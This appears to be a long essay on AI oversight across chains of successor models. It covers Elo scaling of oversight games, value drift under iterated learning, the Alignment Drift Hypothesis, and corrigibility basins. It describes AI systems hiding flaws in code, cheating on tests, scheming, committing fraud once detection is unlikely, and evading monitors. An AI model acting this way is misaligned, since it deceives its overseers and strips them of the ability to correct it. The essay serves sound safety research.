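Debate works better with a more capable judge but not with more capable debaters, presumably because each debater's extra skill offsets the other's. This held on three of four sets of questions. On the fourth, neither the judge's ability nor the debaters' made much difference. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) applies debate to training and concludes that hearing a critic's argument helps a weaker judge score a stronger model's answers.

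The code game has the most worrying slopes, because the overseen party gains more from extra ability than the reviewer does. But more capable models won more often because they were more likely to produce a working program that contained the flaw, not because they hid the flaw better. Even the strongest won only about half of their games against the weakest reviewers. The steep slope therefore mostly reflects programming skill, and it might level off once all models can write such programs, unless they also learn to hide the flaws better.

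### Smooth decline or sudden failure?

The formula shows how the slope determines the cost of a wider gap. Suppose overseer and overseen have an even chance when their general ability is equal, and the overseer's ability then stays the same while its opponent's rises. These are the overseer's chances of winning:

| Opponent's lead in general ability | Slope of 1 | Slope of 0.25 | Slope of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
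| 0 points | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 points | 36% | 46% | 50% |
| 200 points | 24% | 43% | 50% |
| 400 points | 9% | 36% | 50% |

Oversight gets steadily worse with a slope of 1, without collapsing at a particular point, and is unaffected by the gap with a slope of 0. This suggests that any breaking point depends on the task, and some tasks may not have one. Weak-to-strong training results also support this, since a larger student recovered more of the gap on language tests and less in chess.

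However, the decline looks smooth partly because the Elo formula always produces a gradual one. It can't show a sudden decline unless the slope itself changes, which happens abruptly at the floor of the curve. If a game requires an ability that models don't yet have, several generations can improve without any effect on oversight before the decline begins. A company that looked only at those generations would wrongly conclude that the gap was harmless.

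An heir's conduct could also change suddenly while the elder's skill declines gradually. Suppose an heir behaves well only because it fears detection. It would gain 1 from an undetected fraud and lose 9 if its elder caught it, so fraud becomes worthwhile once the chance of detection drops below 10%. With a slope of 1 and an even start, this happens when the heir leads by about 380 points. The elder would see good conduct until then and might mistake it for honesty.

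The measured gaps were too small to show what happens at much larger ones. The strongest model in the study was 274 points ahead of the weakest, a lead that would win a chat comparison about 83% of the time. Engels and colleagues estimate the overseer's chances at a gap of 400 points, from 9% in the wargame to 52% in debate, but these figures are extrapolations and allow for oversight in several steps. The debate figure is also little better than chance, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

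The games also differ a good deal from real oversight. The models were playing assigned parts, and a model that can describe an escape in a story may be unable to carry one out. But a system that really wanted to avoid oversight might try harder or choose better moments than one following instructions. In the debates, the two sides always opposed each other, whereas two capable systems might agree to mislead the judge. The hidden flaws in the code game were often obvious to people, and each was confined to a short program.

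Chat rankings are also an imperfect measure of ability, because they partly reflect which answers people like. A model could climb the ranking by becoming friendlier, without getting better at checking code or detecting lies. Oversight skill would then look flat even if it rose with intelligence. The experiments ended in April 2025, and their top-ranked model was a version of GPT-4o, which later models have far surpassed, so some of the slopes may since have steepened or reached a ceiling.

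## What happens to values copied through a long chain of heirs?

A value can survive each handoff almost intact and still be lost over a hundred of them. A hundred handoffs would take a human family about 2,500 years, but AI models that replace one another every two and a half months would complete them in about 21 years. The value's survival depends less on the size of each error than on whether the errors tend to go in the same direction.

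### Do small errors cancel out?

Suppose we place people on a line by how strict they are about honesty. The first ancestor, at 0, tells a white lie now and then. Someone at 1 lies whenever it's convenient, and someone at −1 won't tell even a white lie. Each heir's position differs from their elder's by a random error of about 0.05 in either direction.

| What happens at each handoff | Where the heirs are after 100 handoffs |
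|---|---|
| Random error only | Typically 0.5 from the ancestor, on either side |
| Random error, and each heir is 0.02 laxer than their elder | About 2 from the ancestor, give or take 0.5 |
| Random error, and each heir moves 10% of the way to a fixed point | Typically within about 0.11 of the fixed point |

Random copying errors partly cancel out. A hundred errors of 0.05 would add up to 5 if they all went the same way, but their typical total is 0.05 × √100, or 0.5. A steady bias doesn't cancel, so it eventually shifts values further than larger random errors do. It is also hard to detect early. Even if a historian could measure every heir's position exactly, it would take about 25 handoffs to distinguish a bias of 0.02 from random error, and by then the bias would have moved the heirs by 0.5.

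With a 10% pull, each heir keeps 90% of the elder's distance from the fixed point and adds a new error. The spread *s* settles where the errors add as much as the pull removes:

*s*² = 0.9² × *s*² + 0.05²

This gives a spread of about 0.11, however long the chain. The pull makes the heirs' values stable, but it doesn't necessarily keep them close to the ancestor's. If the fixed point is at 3, the heirs cover half the distance in about seven handoffs and then stay near 3, further from the ancestor than the steady bias would have taken them. The pull can be back to 0 only if later heirs can find out what the ancestor thought. Otherwise, the fixed point is likely to be whatever the heirs find natural.

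### Why the heirs' bias can win

Research on how languages change has made this idea precise. In iterated learning, each person learns from someone who learned in the same way. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analysed chains of learners who use Bayes' rule to combine their lessons with a prior bias. Each learner then samples a belief, so one who is 70% confident in a rule adopts it 70% of the time.

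They proved that, after enough handoffs, the chance that an heir holds a belief equals the probability that the learners' bias gave it before any lessons, whatever the first teacher believed.

For example, suppose a founder believes in strict honesty, but her heirs are all biased 80 to 20 in favor of a rule that allows white lies. Each elder gives one lesson, which points to the wrong rule 10% of the time. If the lesson points to strict honesty, the heir's confidence in that rule becomes

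(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

If it points to white lies, the heir's confidence in strict honesty is only 3%. The first heir therefore adopts strict honesty about 63% of the time. These are the chances for later heirs, and for chains with more reliable lessons:

| Handoffs | 10% of lessons mislead | 1% mislead | 0.1% mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 95% | over 99% |
| 10 | 20% | 63% | 95% |
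| 100 | 20% | 20% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Better lessons delay the loss of the founder's values but don't change which values the chain ends with. This is because the founder taught only the first heir, while the heirs' bias acts at every handoff.

The proof assumes that all the learners have the same bias and learn in the same way. It also assumes that each learns only from the previous generation, either from one person or from a random member of a large population, and knows how reliable the lessons are. Finally, no belief can be certain to persist once a learner adopts it. If the lessons in the example never misled anyone, strict honesty would be such a belief, and the founder's rule would last forever.

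The result also changes if heirs always adopt the likeliest rule instead of sampling. If a quarter of the lessons mislead, an heir is never more than 43% confident in strict honesty after a lesson, so an 80% bias toward white lies leads every heir to choose them from the first handoff on. If only a tenth mislead, heirs believe each lesson, and the chain eventually spends half its time on each rule. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* points out that cultural transmission often amplifies weak biases, so a feature that nearly all languages share needn't reflect a strong preference in the people who learn them.

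Real heirs also differ from one another. In Navarro and Perfors's simulations in *When extremists win*, the learners with the most extreme biases distorted the outcome. This makes sense because a stubborn heir ignores the lessons and teaches his own view, which more open-minded heirs then pass on faithfully. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, found that learning from several teachers also weakens the link between the learners' bias and the outcome. The theorem therefore predicts the direction of the pull better than it predicts exactly where a real chain will end.

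### Chains of people in the laboratory

How fast a chain changes depends on how much each elder teaches. Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013), in *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information*, worked this out for learners who estimate a quantity, such as a position on the honesty line. Each heir takes a weighted average of the elder's examples and their own bias. The weight on the examples is

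*m* / (*m* + *k*)

Here *m* is the number of examples, and *k* is the number needed to match the bias's influence. If *k* is 1, nine examples give a weight of 0.9, which corresponds to the 10% pull in the first table. With the same *k*, each elder would have to give about 144 examples for the heirs to keep half of the founder's distance from their bias after 100 handoffs.

The researchers then tested the effect on 135 people in Australia and the United States. Participants saw a horizontal bar and guessed the matching height on a vertical scale. People naturally expect longer bars to go with greater heights, but the first person in each chain learned the reverse. Each later person learned from the previous one's answers, for up to 11 generations.

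When each person saw only four examples, all five chains switched to the natural rule, after one to ten generations. Only two of five switched when each person saw 40 different examples, and again only two when each person saw the same four examples ten times each. In an earlier experiment that Griffiths and colleagues describe, 28 of 32 chains ended at the natural rule, whatever the first person had learned. Color names seem to behave similarly. Languages with only three color terms usually have one for light colors, one for dark and one for reddish, and *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* reports that chains of learners moved towards such patterns.

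These experiments support the theory for simple facts and categories. They are weaker evidence about values, because nobody in them cared about the rule, knew the person who had taught it, or tried to preserve it. A family trying to preserve a standard can repeat the lesson for 20 years and notice when a child has misunderstood it.

### When each heir is more capable than the last

The theorem assumes that the heirs' bias stays the same, but an heir's ability may change what it finds natural. For instance, a more capable heir might notice options its elder never considered, or find some of its elder's rules needlessly crude.

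If the fixed point moves by 0.02 at each handoff, heirs with a 10% pull toward it end up following 0.18 behind. After 100 handoffs, the fixed point is at 2 and the heirs are at about 1.8, nearly as far from the ancestor as the steady bias would have taken them. A strong pull would then be a reason for concern, because it makes the heirs follow their changing bias more closely.

Greater ability could also help preserve the ancestor's values. A capable heir may learn more from each example, which gives the elder's lessons more weight and slows the change. It may also be better at working out what the elder meant, as when a student model corrects its teacher's careless labels. Whether ability helps or hurts overall probably depends on the value. It is more likely to help where the heir already has the right concept, and to hurt where the heir has its own reasons to prefer a different standard.

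### Six centuries in German towns

Some human values have lasted much longer than a 10% pull would suggest. *Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) studies antisemitism in German towns. When the Black Death arrived in 1348, people in many towns, but not all, blamed their Jewish neighbours and murdered them. Nearly 600 years later, the towns with medieval massacres had more attacks on Jews in the 1920s, more votes for the Nazi Party and more deportations after 1933 than the others. The hatred persisted even though many of these towns had no Jewish residents for centuries in between.

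About 23 generations separate the Black Death from the Nazis' rise. If each generation had moved 10% of the way towards a common national attitude, only about 9% of the original difference between towns would have remained. The real shift per generation was probably smaller, though we can't tell from the records by how much. Attacks were rare in the 1920s, so even a small difference in average attitudes could make them several times more common.

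The link was weaker in towns with more trade or immigration. Merchants had practical reasons to deal with outsiders, and newcomers raised children with other views, so both could interrupt the chain. This fits Giuliano and Nunn's finding that tradition matters less to people whose ancestors' surroundings were less stable. For AI, the German case suggests that a community can preserve an attitude, even one not worth preserving, through many handoffs without anyone planning it.

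### Models that learn from earlier models' text

Language models can form chains like those in the laboratory, because each can train on text the previous one wrote. In earlier experiments, such models started repeating themselves within ten generations. Theory predicts a much slower decline. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced part of the discrepancy to the software that generates the text.

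A language model uses random numbers to help choose each word. In some setups, the software reuses the same random numbers for every text in every generation. A phrase favored by luck in one generation then becomes more likely through training, and its advantage grows in the next, so the repeated accident acts like a steady bias. If each generation draws new random numbers, the accidents differ and partly cancel. In one small model, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 98% to 15% in three generations when the numbers were reused, but was still 95% when each generation drew new ones.

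With the repeated accident removed, five of the eight models changed slowly, but the other three became incoherent within three generations.

The same researchers also trained eight small models from six organisations on a shared pool of the models' own writing. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) reports that all eight changed in the same direction. Common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 per thousand to 78 over five generations, and the texts increasingly ended in strings of loosely related words. The change slowed between the fifth and tenth generations, as one would expect if the models were approaching a fixed point.

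When one model wrote 90% of the pool, the others didn't end up writing more like it than they did when all eight contributed equally. Its main effect was to slow the change. Filling half the pool with human text also slowed the change, leaving the models about 1.7 generations behind after five, but they continued in the same direction. This looks a lot like iterated learning, in which better lessons slow the change but the learners' shared bias determines where it ends up. However, five generations are too few to tell whether enough human text would eventually stop the change.

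These chains can also be treated like a small population of animals, in which rare genes disappear by chance. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) measures diversity as the chance that two random samples of a model's output are of different kinds. If each generation learns only from *n* samples of its parent's output, it loses on average 1/*n* of the remaining diversity. With 200 samples per generation, about 61% of the original diversity would remain after 100 generations.

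In this model, adding a few real examples at every generation prevents most of the loss. If *m* of them join a much larger number of inherited samples, diversity settles at about

2*m* / (2*m* + 1)

of its original level. One real example per generation preserves two-thirds and ten preserve 95%, however large the inherited sample is.

A rare standard can disappear while overall diversity still looks healthy. Suppose a rule about what to do when somebody confesses to a crime is relevant in one conversation in 10,000. A random sample of 10,000 real conversations per generation has only a 63% chance of including an example. Choosing examples deliberately works much better than sampling at random. In one of Gilestro's simulations, using a fixed number of real examples on one topic saved about half of its rare items, compared with 7% when the examples were spread over ten topics. Real trained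 networks also added their own biases, and an image model lost variety faster than chance alone would predict.

In a related experiment without retraining, Łapacz and Pawlak (2026), in *Anchored or Drifting*, repeatedly gave a model its own output to continue or redraw. Material from the model's training changed slowly, while unfamiliar material soon lost its details. In a test with small image models, over 90% of unfamiliar pictures ended up closer to the training pictures than they had started. A standard that resembles much of what a model has read may therefore survive repeated copying better than an unusual one. But pictures and prose style aren't values, and none of these experiments tested whether the models became less honest or more willing to do harm.

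### How much does conduct change between releases?

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring conduct. They tested three successive generations of each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on truthfulness, social bias and safety. Each model answered the same 200 questions from each of five tests, in three wordings.

Scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points between adjacent generations, compared with about 2 points from chance alone. Of these changes, 47.5% were for the worse. Qwen's truthfulness score rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%, while Mistral's stayed within about a point of 51%.

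The published scores also allow a rough test of whether these changes cancel out or accumulate. If scores only fluctuated around a fixed level, the first and third generations would differ by about as much as neighbouring generations do. They would differ by about 1.4 times as much if the steps were random and independent, and by twice as much if scores moved steadily in one direction. They actually differ by 10.8 points on average, or 1.35 times the gap between neighbouring generations. This is close to the random case, but two steps in only four families are too few to be sure.

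The changes aren't necessarily value drift, since developers also changed the training text, the methods and sometimes the size of the model, and may have intended some of the results. All the models had 12 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the tests were altered versions of the standard ones. Multiple-choice answers are only indirect evidence of how a model behaves. The audit does show that a company shouldn't assume a new model will match its predecessor's good scores.

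Some forces also keep conduct the same. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that rules written for today's models may carry over to far more capable ones by default. Successors learn from their predecessors' answers, customers build software that relies on familiar behavior, and staff are reluctant to reopen a document that took months to agree on. If research sped up greatly, managers might keep the old rules because they had no time to write new ones. Successors could then keep outdated written rules while their conduct drifts in ways those rules don't cover.

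### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

In 2025 Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal proposed the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. They suggest that an AI system that starts out aligned, meaning that it behaves as its makers intend, will generally become misaligned after enough modifications if the tests for alignment are fixed and unreliable. They expect this even if developers keep selecting versions that look aligned.

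One hypothesis is that alignment tends to fade, like the heat of a warm pot in a cold room. There are few ways for a system to have exactly the intended values and many ways to have others, so random changes should tend to move it away from the intended ones. Developers can counter this drift with tests such as lie detectors. But if they keep using the same imperfect test to reject misaligned systems, those that remain will increasingly be ones the test misses, and the correction will gradually weaken.

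Clymer and colleagues themselves raise a strong objection to the hypothesis. A system that is both misaligned and good at hiding it is also a rare arrangement, so it isn't obvious why random changes would produce one. The hypothesis holds only if there are many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned, and they know of no experiment that has tested this.

The first of two toy models of the idea is a population of 10,000 agents that differ in how readily they drift and how easily developers can detect the drift. Selection removes the agents that drift fastest, so the remaining population drifts more and more slowly. Alignment falls roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the loss between steps 100 and 1,000 is about the same as between steps 10 and 100. But if few agents drift slowly to begin with, a lot of hidden misalignment can build up before the decline levels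 off.

The second toy model represents training with four numbers, including the system's alignment and the detector's error. Occasional nudges make the system less aligned. Each time the detector detects this, training improves the system a little but also makes the detector a little less accurate, because both changes raise the score. Eventually the detector shows full alignment while real alignment falls to zero. Adding a penalty for distorting the detector kept the system mostly aligned. Such a penalty is plausible, since distorting the detector might also damage something the system needs for its work.

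The experiment with real models was inconclusive. It fine-tuned two language models and gave them dilemmas between obeying the law and protecting themselves. In one, the model could give legislators honest advice about an AI off-switch or exaggerate its dangers. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters hardly changed. GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so, which the hypothesis doesn't predict.

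Clymer and colleagues think the hypothesis is probably false for current language models. They note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its developers didn't train to be honest or harmless, still reasoned in mostly benign ways. They expect drift either won't happen in general or will be slow enough for better tests to keep up, although they don't rule it out for more powerful systems. Their doubts seem justified, but the danger in the second toy model is real for long chains. An elder that uses the same test to correct its heirs and to measure its success may see perfect scores long after the test has stopped working.

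### Can an exact record keep the chain in place?

People have always had to pass on values through fallible memories and ambiguous books, but digital records can be much more exact. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) explains that a computer can store several copies of a file and restore each damaged part to the version that most copies share. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of an error at a given point in the file, the chance that at least two are wrong there is about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance that most are wrong falls to about 0.001%. Keeping copies on different continents also protects the record against fires and earthquakes.

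A record reduces drift because every heir can learn from the original rather than from the previous heir. If each copy adds a random error of 0.05 and no bias, the hundredth heir is then typically 0.05 from the ancestor instead of 0.5. A record also greatly reduces the effect of the heirs' bias. Suppose the bias favors a point at a distance of 1 from the ancestor, and each heir gives that point a weight of 10%. The heirs end up near 1 if each learns from the previous one, but they all stay near 0.1 if each learns from the record.

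This works only if nobody replaces the original with an heir's version. In Gilestro's simulations, a population that adopted its own impoverished output as the new standard never recovered what it had lost, even when it later received real data.

Even when a value is recorded exactly, each generation has to interpret the record. The American ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" has had the same wording since 1791, when federal law still allowed whipping for theft. Most judges today would consider whipping cruel. This could mean that the country's values have changed, or that people now apply the same value more consistently, and we can't tell which from the text alone.

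Forethought identifies this problem for AI too. Error correction protects the stored information, but it can't prevent a system from changing its values as it learns. If new discoveries change how the system understands a concept its goal depends on, such as "death" or "consent", the goal may change even if the file has no errors. A more capable heir is likely to make more such discoveries, so the record may become most ambiguous when the capability gap is largest.

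A company can reduce the ambiguity of a text by also consulting an old model, whereas nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about gene editing. Someone would first have to brief the old model on what has changed since it was trained, and that person could influence its answer. Forethought suggests briefing several copies in different ways, letting them discuss the case, and taking a majority vote to remove random differences.

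Those precautions wouldn't help if none of the copies could understand the case. An old model might give a confident opinion on a technology that only its much more capable heir understands, and the heir might be right to overrule it. If the two disagreed, people would know the record was ambiguous, but they would still have to decide whether the heir had understood the old model's value better or had replaced it with one of its own.

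## Are many small handoffs safer than one large one?

A company could reach a far more capable AI in one large handoff, or in many small ones in which each model builds and checks a successor only slightly more capable than itself. In a small handoff, the older model can still follow most of its successor's work. But more handoffs mean more chances to pass on values wrongly, and small errors in the same direction add up.

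### The case for small steps

A 2025 post, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, defends small steps in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It takes the book's main argument to be that developers can train an AI only in situations where it can't do much harm, but a far more capable version will have options that never came up in training. For example, it might be able to replace people with puppets that praise it all day, and no reward in training could have taught it not to.

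According to the post, people only have to make sure that a model about as capable as they are is trustworthy. That model does the same for a slightly more capable successor, and so on. Each elder therefore faces roughly the problem that people faced at the start, and none has to prepare an heir for such a large change. As later systems do more work that needs checking, they can also take on more of the checking.

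The post measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. Suppose developers trust an agent with 12-month research tasks and ask it to build a successor they can trust with 24-month tasks. The plan works only if building that successor is a 12-month task. The agent also needs some way to check work it couldn't do. The post suggests that many copies of the agent could work together to check one successor. The agent could also set questions to which it already has the answers, as a teacher with an answer book can mark the work of a cleverer pupil. For example, it could ask the successor to forecast events that have since happened.

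Both suggestions have limits. Copies can share the checking only if it divides into parts that each copy understands. For example, a hundred people who can't read Chinese can't check a Chinese translation any better than one can. There are known answers about past elections and share prices, but not about whether a model's values are good.

The post only requires the first model to follow instructions on research tasks much like the ones it trained on. That model can then build a successor that follows instructions in more situations. A much later model might pass the post's "god emperor test", meaning it would keep democratic institutions in power even when it could do whatever it liked. The author doesn't expect the first model to be fit for unlimited power, and thinks most people would fail the test.

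Elders could also make up for lesser ability with greater resources. In a discussion of *superintelligence of the gaps*, one participant proposed that the most capable trusted systems should always supervise their successor, at first with more total resources than the successor has. Another participant thought this was far from enough. The first agreed that this approach couldn't bring the risk of disaster below 1%, but thought it might keep the risk under 25%.

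### What a 2% risk adds up to

A commenter called Vaniver replied to the 2025 post that each handoff may lose something. If values have a 98% chance of surviving each one, their chance of surviving *n* handoffs is 0.98ⁿ, or 82% after 10, 36% after 50 and 13% after 100. At the recent pace of releases, that many handoffs would take about 2, 10 and 21 years respectively. The chain also needs a trustworthy first model, and Vaniver warns against mistaking a model that isn't yet dangerous for a trustworthy one.

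Engels and colleagues suggest expressing this kind of risk as a half-life, the time until the chance that people are still in control falls to 50%. If the risk is 2% per handoff, the half-life is about 34 handoffs, or seven years. People would have a 90% chance of still being in control after 100 handoffs only if the risk at each were about one in 950 or lower.

Vaniver chose 98% as an illustration, and the calculation leaves out the size of the steps. If the risk shrinks in proportion to the capability gap between elder and heir, the number of handoffs hardly matters. Ten handoffs with a 1% risk each and 100 with a 0.1% risk each both succeed about 90% of the time. Small steps are worse if every handoff carries some risk that doesn't shrink with the gap, such as a clerical mistake in the training instructions. They are better if risk falls faster than the gap does. This could happen if elders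 caught nearly every fault in a slightly more capable heir and hardly any in a much more capable one.

The calculation also treats the handoffs as independent risks. The 2% might instead be the chance that the method doesn't work at all. In that case, a method that worked once would work every time, and the chance of success would still be 98% after 100 handoffs.

Finally, the risk may change along the way. The post expects each generation to get better at building trustworthy heirs, which would reduce it. If heirs become harder to check faster than elders become better at checking, it would rise. These are the chances that values survive if the risk starts at 2%:

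| Risk at each handoff | 10 handoffs | 50 handoffs | 100 handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| Halves every 35 handoffs | 83% | 52% | 41% |
| Halves every 7 handoffs | 87% | 81% | 81% |
| Doubles every 35 handoffs | 80% | 18% | 0.1% |

Whether the risk of failure at each handoff is 0.1% or 2% matters little over ten handoffs but a great deal over 100. A short run of successes is weak evidence about a long chain, because ten good handoffs in a row are only about 1.2 times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one.

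### New abilities, new problems

Vaniver also doubts that each elder faces the same problem as the last. Someone might stop models from making up facts by tracking whether a model thinks it knows the answer. This would make a model a better overseer in general, but it wouldn't help much with the next problem, such as flattery. Likewise, an AI that never breaks accounting rules has had no practice at running a huge construction project without seizing control of it. If trustworthiness consists of experience with thousands of awkward cases, each new level of ability will bring cases that no elder has seen. Vaniver compares this to computer security, where engineers never run out of holes to fix because every new feature creates more.

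Earlier in the discussion, Vaniver pointed out that Claude still cheats on programming tasks that take an hour. A program can detect whether Claude has altered the tests for its own code, but Vaniver asked how people would judge whether one AI's proposed change to another makes the second more trustworthy. The post's author answered that people won't have to check the most advanced work themselves, because a slightly weaker system will check it, and a still weaker one will have checked that system, and so on back to the first model, whose work people can still evaluate.

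The author accepts that current models sometimes behave very badly, but doubts that they consistently scheme (secretly work against people while appearing to cooperate). In the author's experience, when models scheme only rarely, they tend to report one another, so using other models to monitor them removes most of the risk.

Vaniver is right that a small increase in ability can bring a new kind of problem. A boy of 17 isn't much more capable than he was at 16, but if he has just learned to drive, his parents have new worries. They can rely on traffic laws and the experience of other parents, whereas an AI elder might be the first to face a new problem. Small steps still have an advantage, because new problems are likely to arrive a few at a time. After one large leap, they would all arrive at once, and the elder would understand fewer of them.

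### How many steps are best?

Engels and colleagues model a chain of oversight as a series of games in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one. If the overseer wins, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next, stronger model. People lose control if any overseer loses.

Suppose the chain has to cover a total gap of *D* Elo points in general ability, in *n* equal steps. Let *A* be the overseer's built-in advantage, meaning how far its rating exceeds that of an equally capable opponent. An auditor has an advantage like this because she can demand to see the receipts. If each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides, the chance that every step succeeds is

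(1 / (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *A*)/400)))ⁿ

For a total gap of 400 points, this gives:

| Steps | No advantage | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% | 94% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% | 93% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 37% | 90% |

Adding steps narrows the gap at each one, which improves the overseer's chance at each step, but the overseer then has to win more games. With a 400-point advantage, going from one step to two raises the chance at each step from 50% to 76%, and the chance of winning both is 58%. Going to four steps raises the chance at each step only to 85%, so the chance of winning all four falls to 52%.

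However small the steps, an overseer's chance of success at each one can't be better than it would be against an equally capable opponent. With no other advantage, that chance is 50%, so two steps will both succeed at most 25% of the time, and it is best to cover the whole gap at once. A 400-point advantage raises the limit to 91% per step, but a chain of 100 small steps would need an advantage of about 1,200 points to succeed 90% of the time. In this model, small steps therefore work well with a strong overseer but can't make up for a weak one.

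Engels and colleagues also applied the model to the four games in which they had measured oversight, choosing the best number of steps for each. For a gap of 400 points, they estimate success rates of 13.5% in Mafia, 51.7% in debate (barely better than chance), 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the wargame. By comparison, American regulators want the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 per year.

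In the three games where extra ability helps overseers more than their opponents, the best number of steps rises with the total gap. In the code game, extra ability helps opponents more. Two steps are best there for some gaps, but one step is best for the largest, because later overseers would be at a disadvantage.

The model treats each step as independent, but the steps in a real chain would affect one another. An elder that missed a fault in one heir might catch it in the next, or a faulty heir, once trusted, might approve the same fault in its own successor. The model also treats every defeat as final, but a company that noticed a bad handoff in time could go back to the previous AI.

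A company also doesn't have to trust each new release as soon as it arrives. *Dynamical models of ai governability*, from the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, suggests building new AI with older systems that have a longer record, even when better ones are available. This would mean fewer handoffs of trust but a wider capability gap at each.

### Can heirs repair what they inherit?

The compounding argument assumes that nobody repairs a loss. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a corrigible AI would help repair losses. Even if it knows only roughly what its overseer wants, it knows that the overseer would like it to know better, so it has a reason to help correct its own faults and to build heirs with fewer of them. In a passage quoted in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025), Christiano compares such a series of systems to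 someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam, where a small misstep means a fall. The sides of the ravine lead the walker back to the path. Researchers call this a basin of attraction.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a more demanding version, the "Basin of Good Deference". Deference here means letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building successors, managing risks and deciding strategy. Systems are in the basin if they are trustworthy, wise and competent enough to build successors that are even more so. Willingness to accept correction isn't enough, because a loyal but foolish AI could still build a dangerous successor.

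To be in the basin, the systems must not be scheming, and they must let a chosen group of people correct them or shut them down. They must also do good work where nobody can check it, such as deciding when it is safe to build a more capable successor. All this has to last through the equivalent of decades of human work. Redwood Research thinks AI systems that match the best human safety researchers would be a reasonable target, but says nobody really knows what would be enough.

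Redwood Research recommends deferring to systems only slightly above the minimum ability required, because weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. These systems might still work more than 30 times as fast as people, and could judge when to defer to a more capable successor. Each step in ability would then be small, but people would hand over much of their authority early on. They could hand it over more gradually by keeping strategic decisions for themselves at first, though Redwood Research expects human work to become too slow soon.

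Staying in the basin also takes time. Redwood Research measures this as a tax, the ratio of the effort needed to keep systems trustworthy to the effort needed to make them more capable. Suppose a careless company takes a month to build its next model, and a careful one, with a tax of 100%, takes two. If the careful company started a month ahead, it loses its whole lead in a single step. The tax could be negligible, or keeping systems trustworthy could take ten times as much effort as making them more capable.

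The systems might be able to gain more time, for instance by negotiating a slowdown with rivals. Redwood Research tentatively estimates that, given a good start, they would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of only about a month. This is a guess, and its definition of a good start excludes scheming, which accounts for much of the difficulty. Redwood is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but unsure how it works, and worries more that it may be very hard to enter. It also notes that improving systems might be easier than telling whether they are good enough, so a company could be unable to tell whether it is in the basin.

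### Faults that tests don't reveal

Gillen argues that repair will stop too soon. He imagines a shipbuilder who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake, but has to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years at sea. The builder soon finds and fixes leaks and poor steering. Once the ship passes every test on the lake, he learns nothing about storms from more tests of the same kind, and has to work out from theory how waves and rust will affect it. Gillen thinks AI developers have no comparable theory of how a model will change after it has run large research projects and redesigned parts of itself. Training makes the problem harder, because a model that stops lying in tests may only have learned which lies the tests catch.

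One of Gillen's examples of a hidden fault depends on the capability gap. Suppose a young doctor behaves well by imagining what her mentor would say, but consults him in this way only when she thinks he knows more than she does. Once she has surpassed him in everything, she stops. No test of her conduct as a student would have revealed the problem, and she couldn't have warned anyone because she didn't know about it. A corrigible AI would report the faults it knew of, but it might be no better than its developers at predicting which ones would appear later.

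A commenter asked why an AI couldn't notice and report a change as it began. Another pointed out that people who lose their religious faith often do so gradually, with many signs along the way. Gillen agrees that this can happen, but expects most such changes to be quick once the AI turns its attention to them. Small handoffs should make early warnings more likely, since each heir goes only slightly beyond what its elder has experienced. But Gillen doubts that even a very gradual approach would help much, because an AI that no longer wants correction may already know how to pass the tests.

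He concludes that corrigibility is almost certain to fail under this approach, which is more than his argument supports. He relies largely on a list of faults that could escape testing, which doesn't show how likely they are, and he acknowledges that such lists can exaggerate the danger. But he gives good reason to doubt that heirs will repair their inheritance automatically. He also says things could go well if the engineers, or the AI systems helping them, realise that they can no longer find the important faults and pause to develop designs that people understand better.

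### How to tell repair from decay

Repair and decay can happen at the same time, and the outcome depends on how fast each happens. EleutherAI models this by dividing the work AIs do to build new AI into cooperative and uncooperative shares. Uncooperative work makes future systems harder to oversee and more likely to be uncooperative too. Cooperative work sometimes produces uncooperative successors by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage.

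A simplified version shows how this works. Let *q* be the uncooperative share, *k* the fraction of cooperative work that leaks in each generation, and *f* the fraction of uncooperative work that overseers catch and correct. The next generation's uncooperative share is

(1 − *f*)(*q* + *k*(1 − *q*))

If leakage is 5% and overseers catch half of the uncooperative work, the share settles at about 5%. It settles at 10% if they catch 30%, and at 31% if they catch 10%. If they catch none, it eventually reaches 100%, however small the leakage.

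In EleutherAI's full model, uncooperative systems also develop ways to evade detection, so further faults become harder to catch as the share of these systems rises. With its central estimates, the share starts at 5% and settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk. Either halving the leakage or roughly tripling the effort on monitoring would bring it below 10%. Fixing known faults faster helps less. Even extremely fast repairs leave about 8%, because nobody can repair a fault before someone notices it.

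The 25% isn't a reliable forecast, because EleutherAI treats all misbehavior as if it passed itself on to successors, which EleutherAI says isn't true today. If only a tenth of misbehavior did, the share would settle at about 1.5%.

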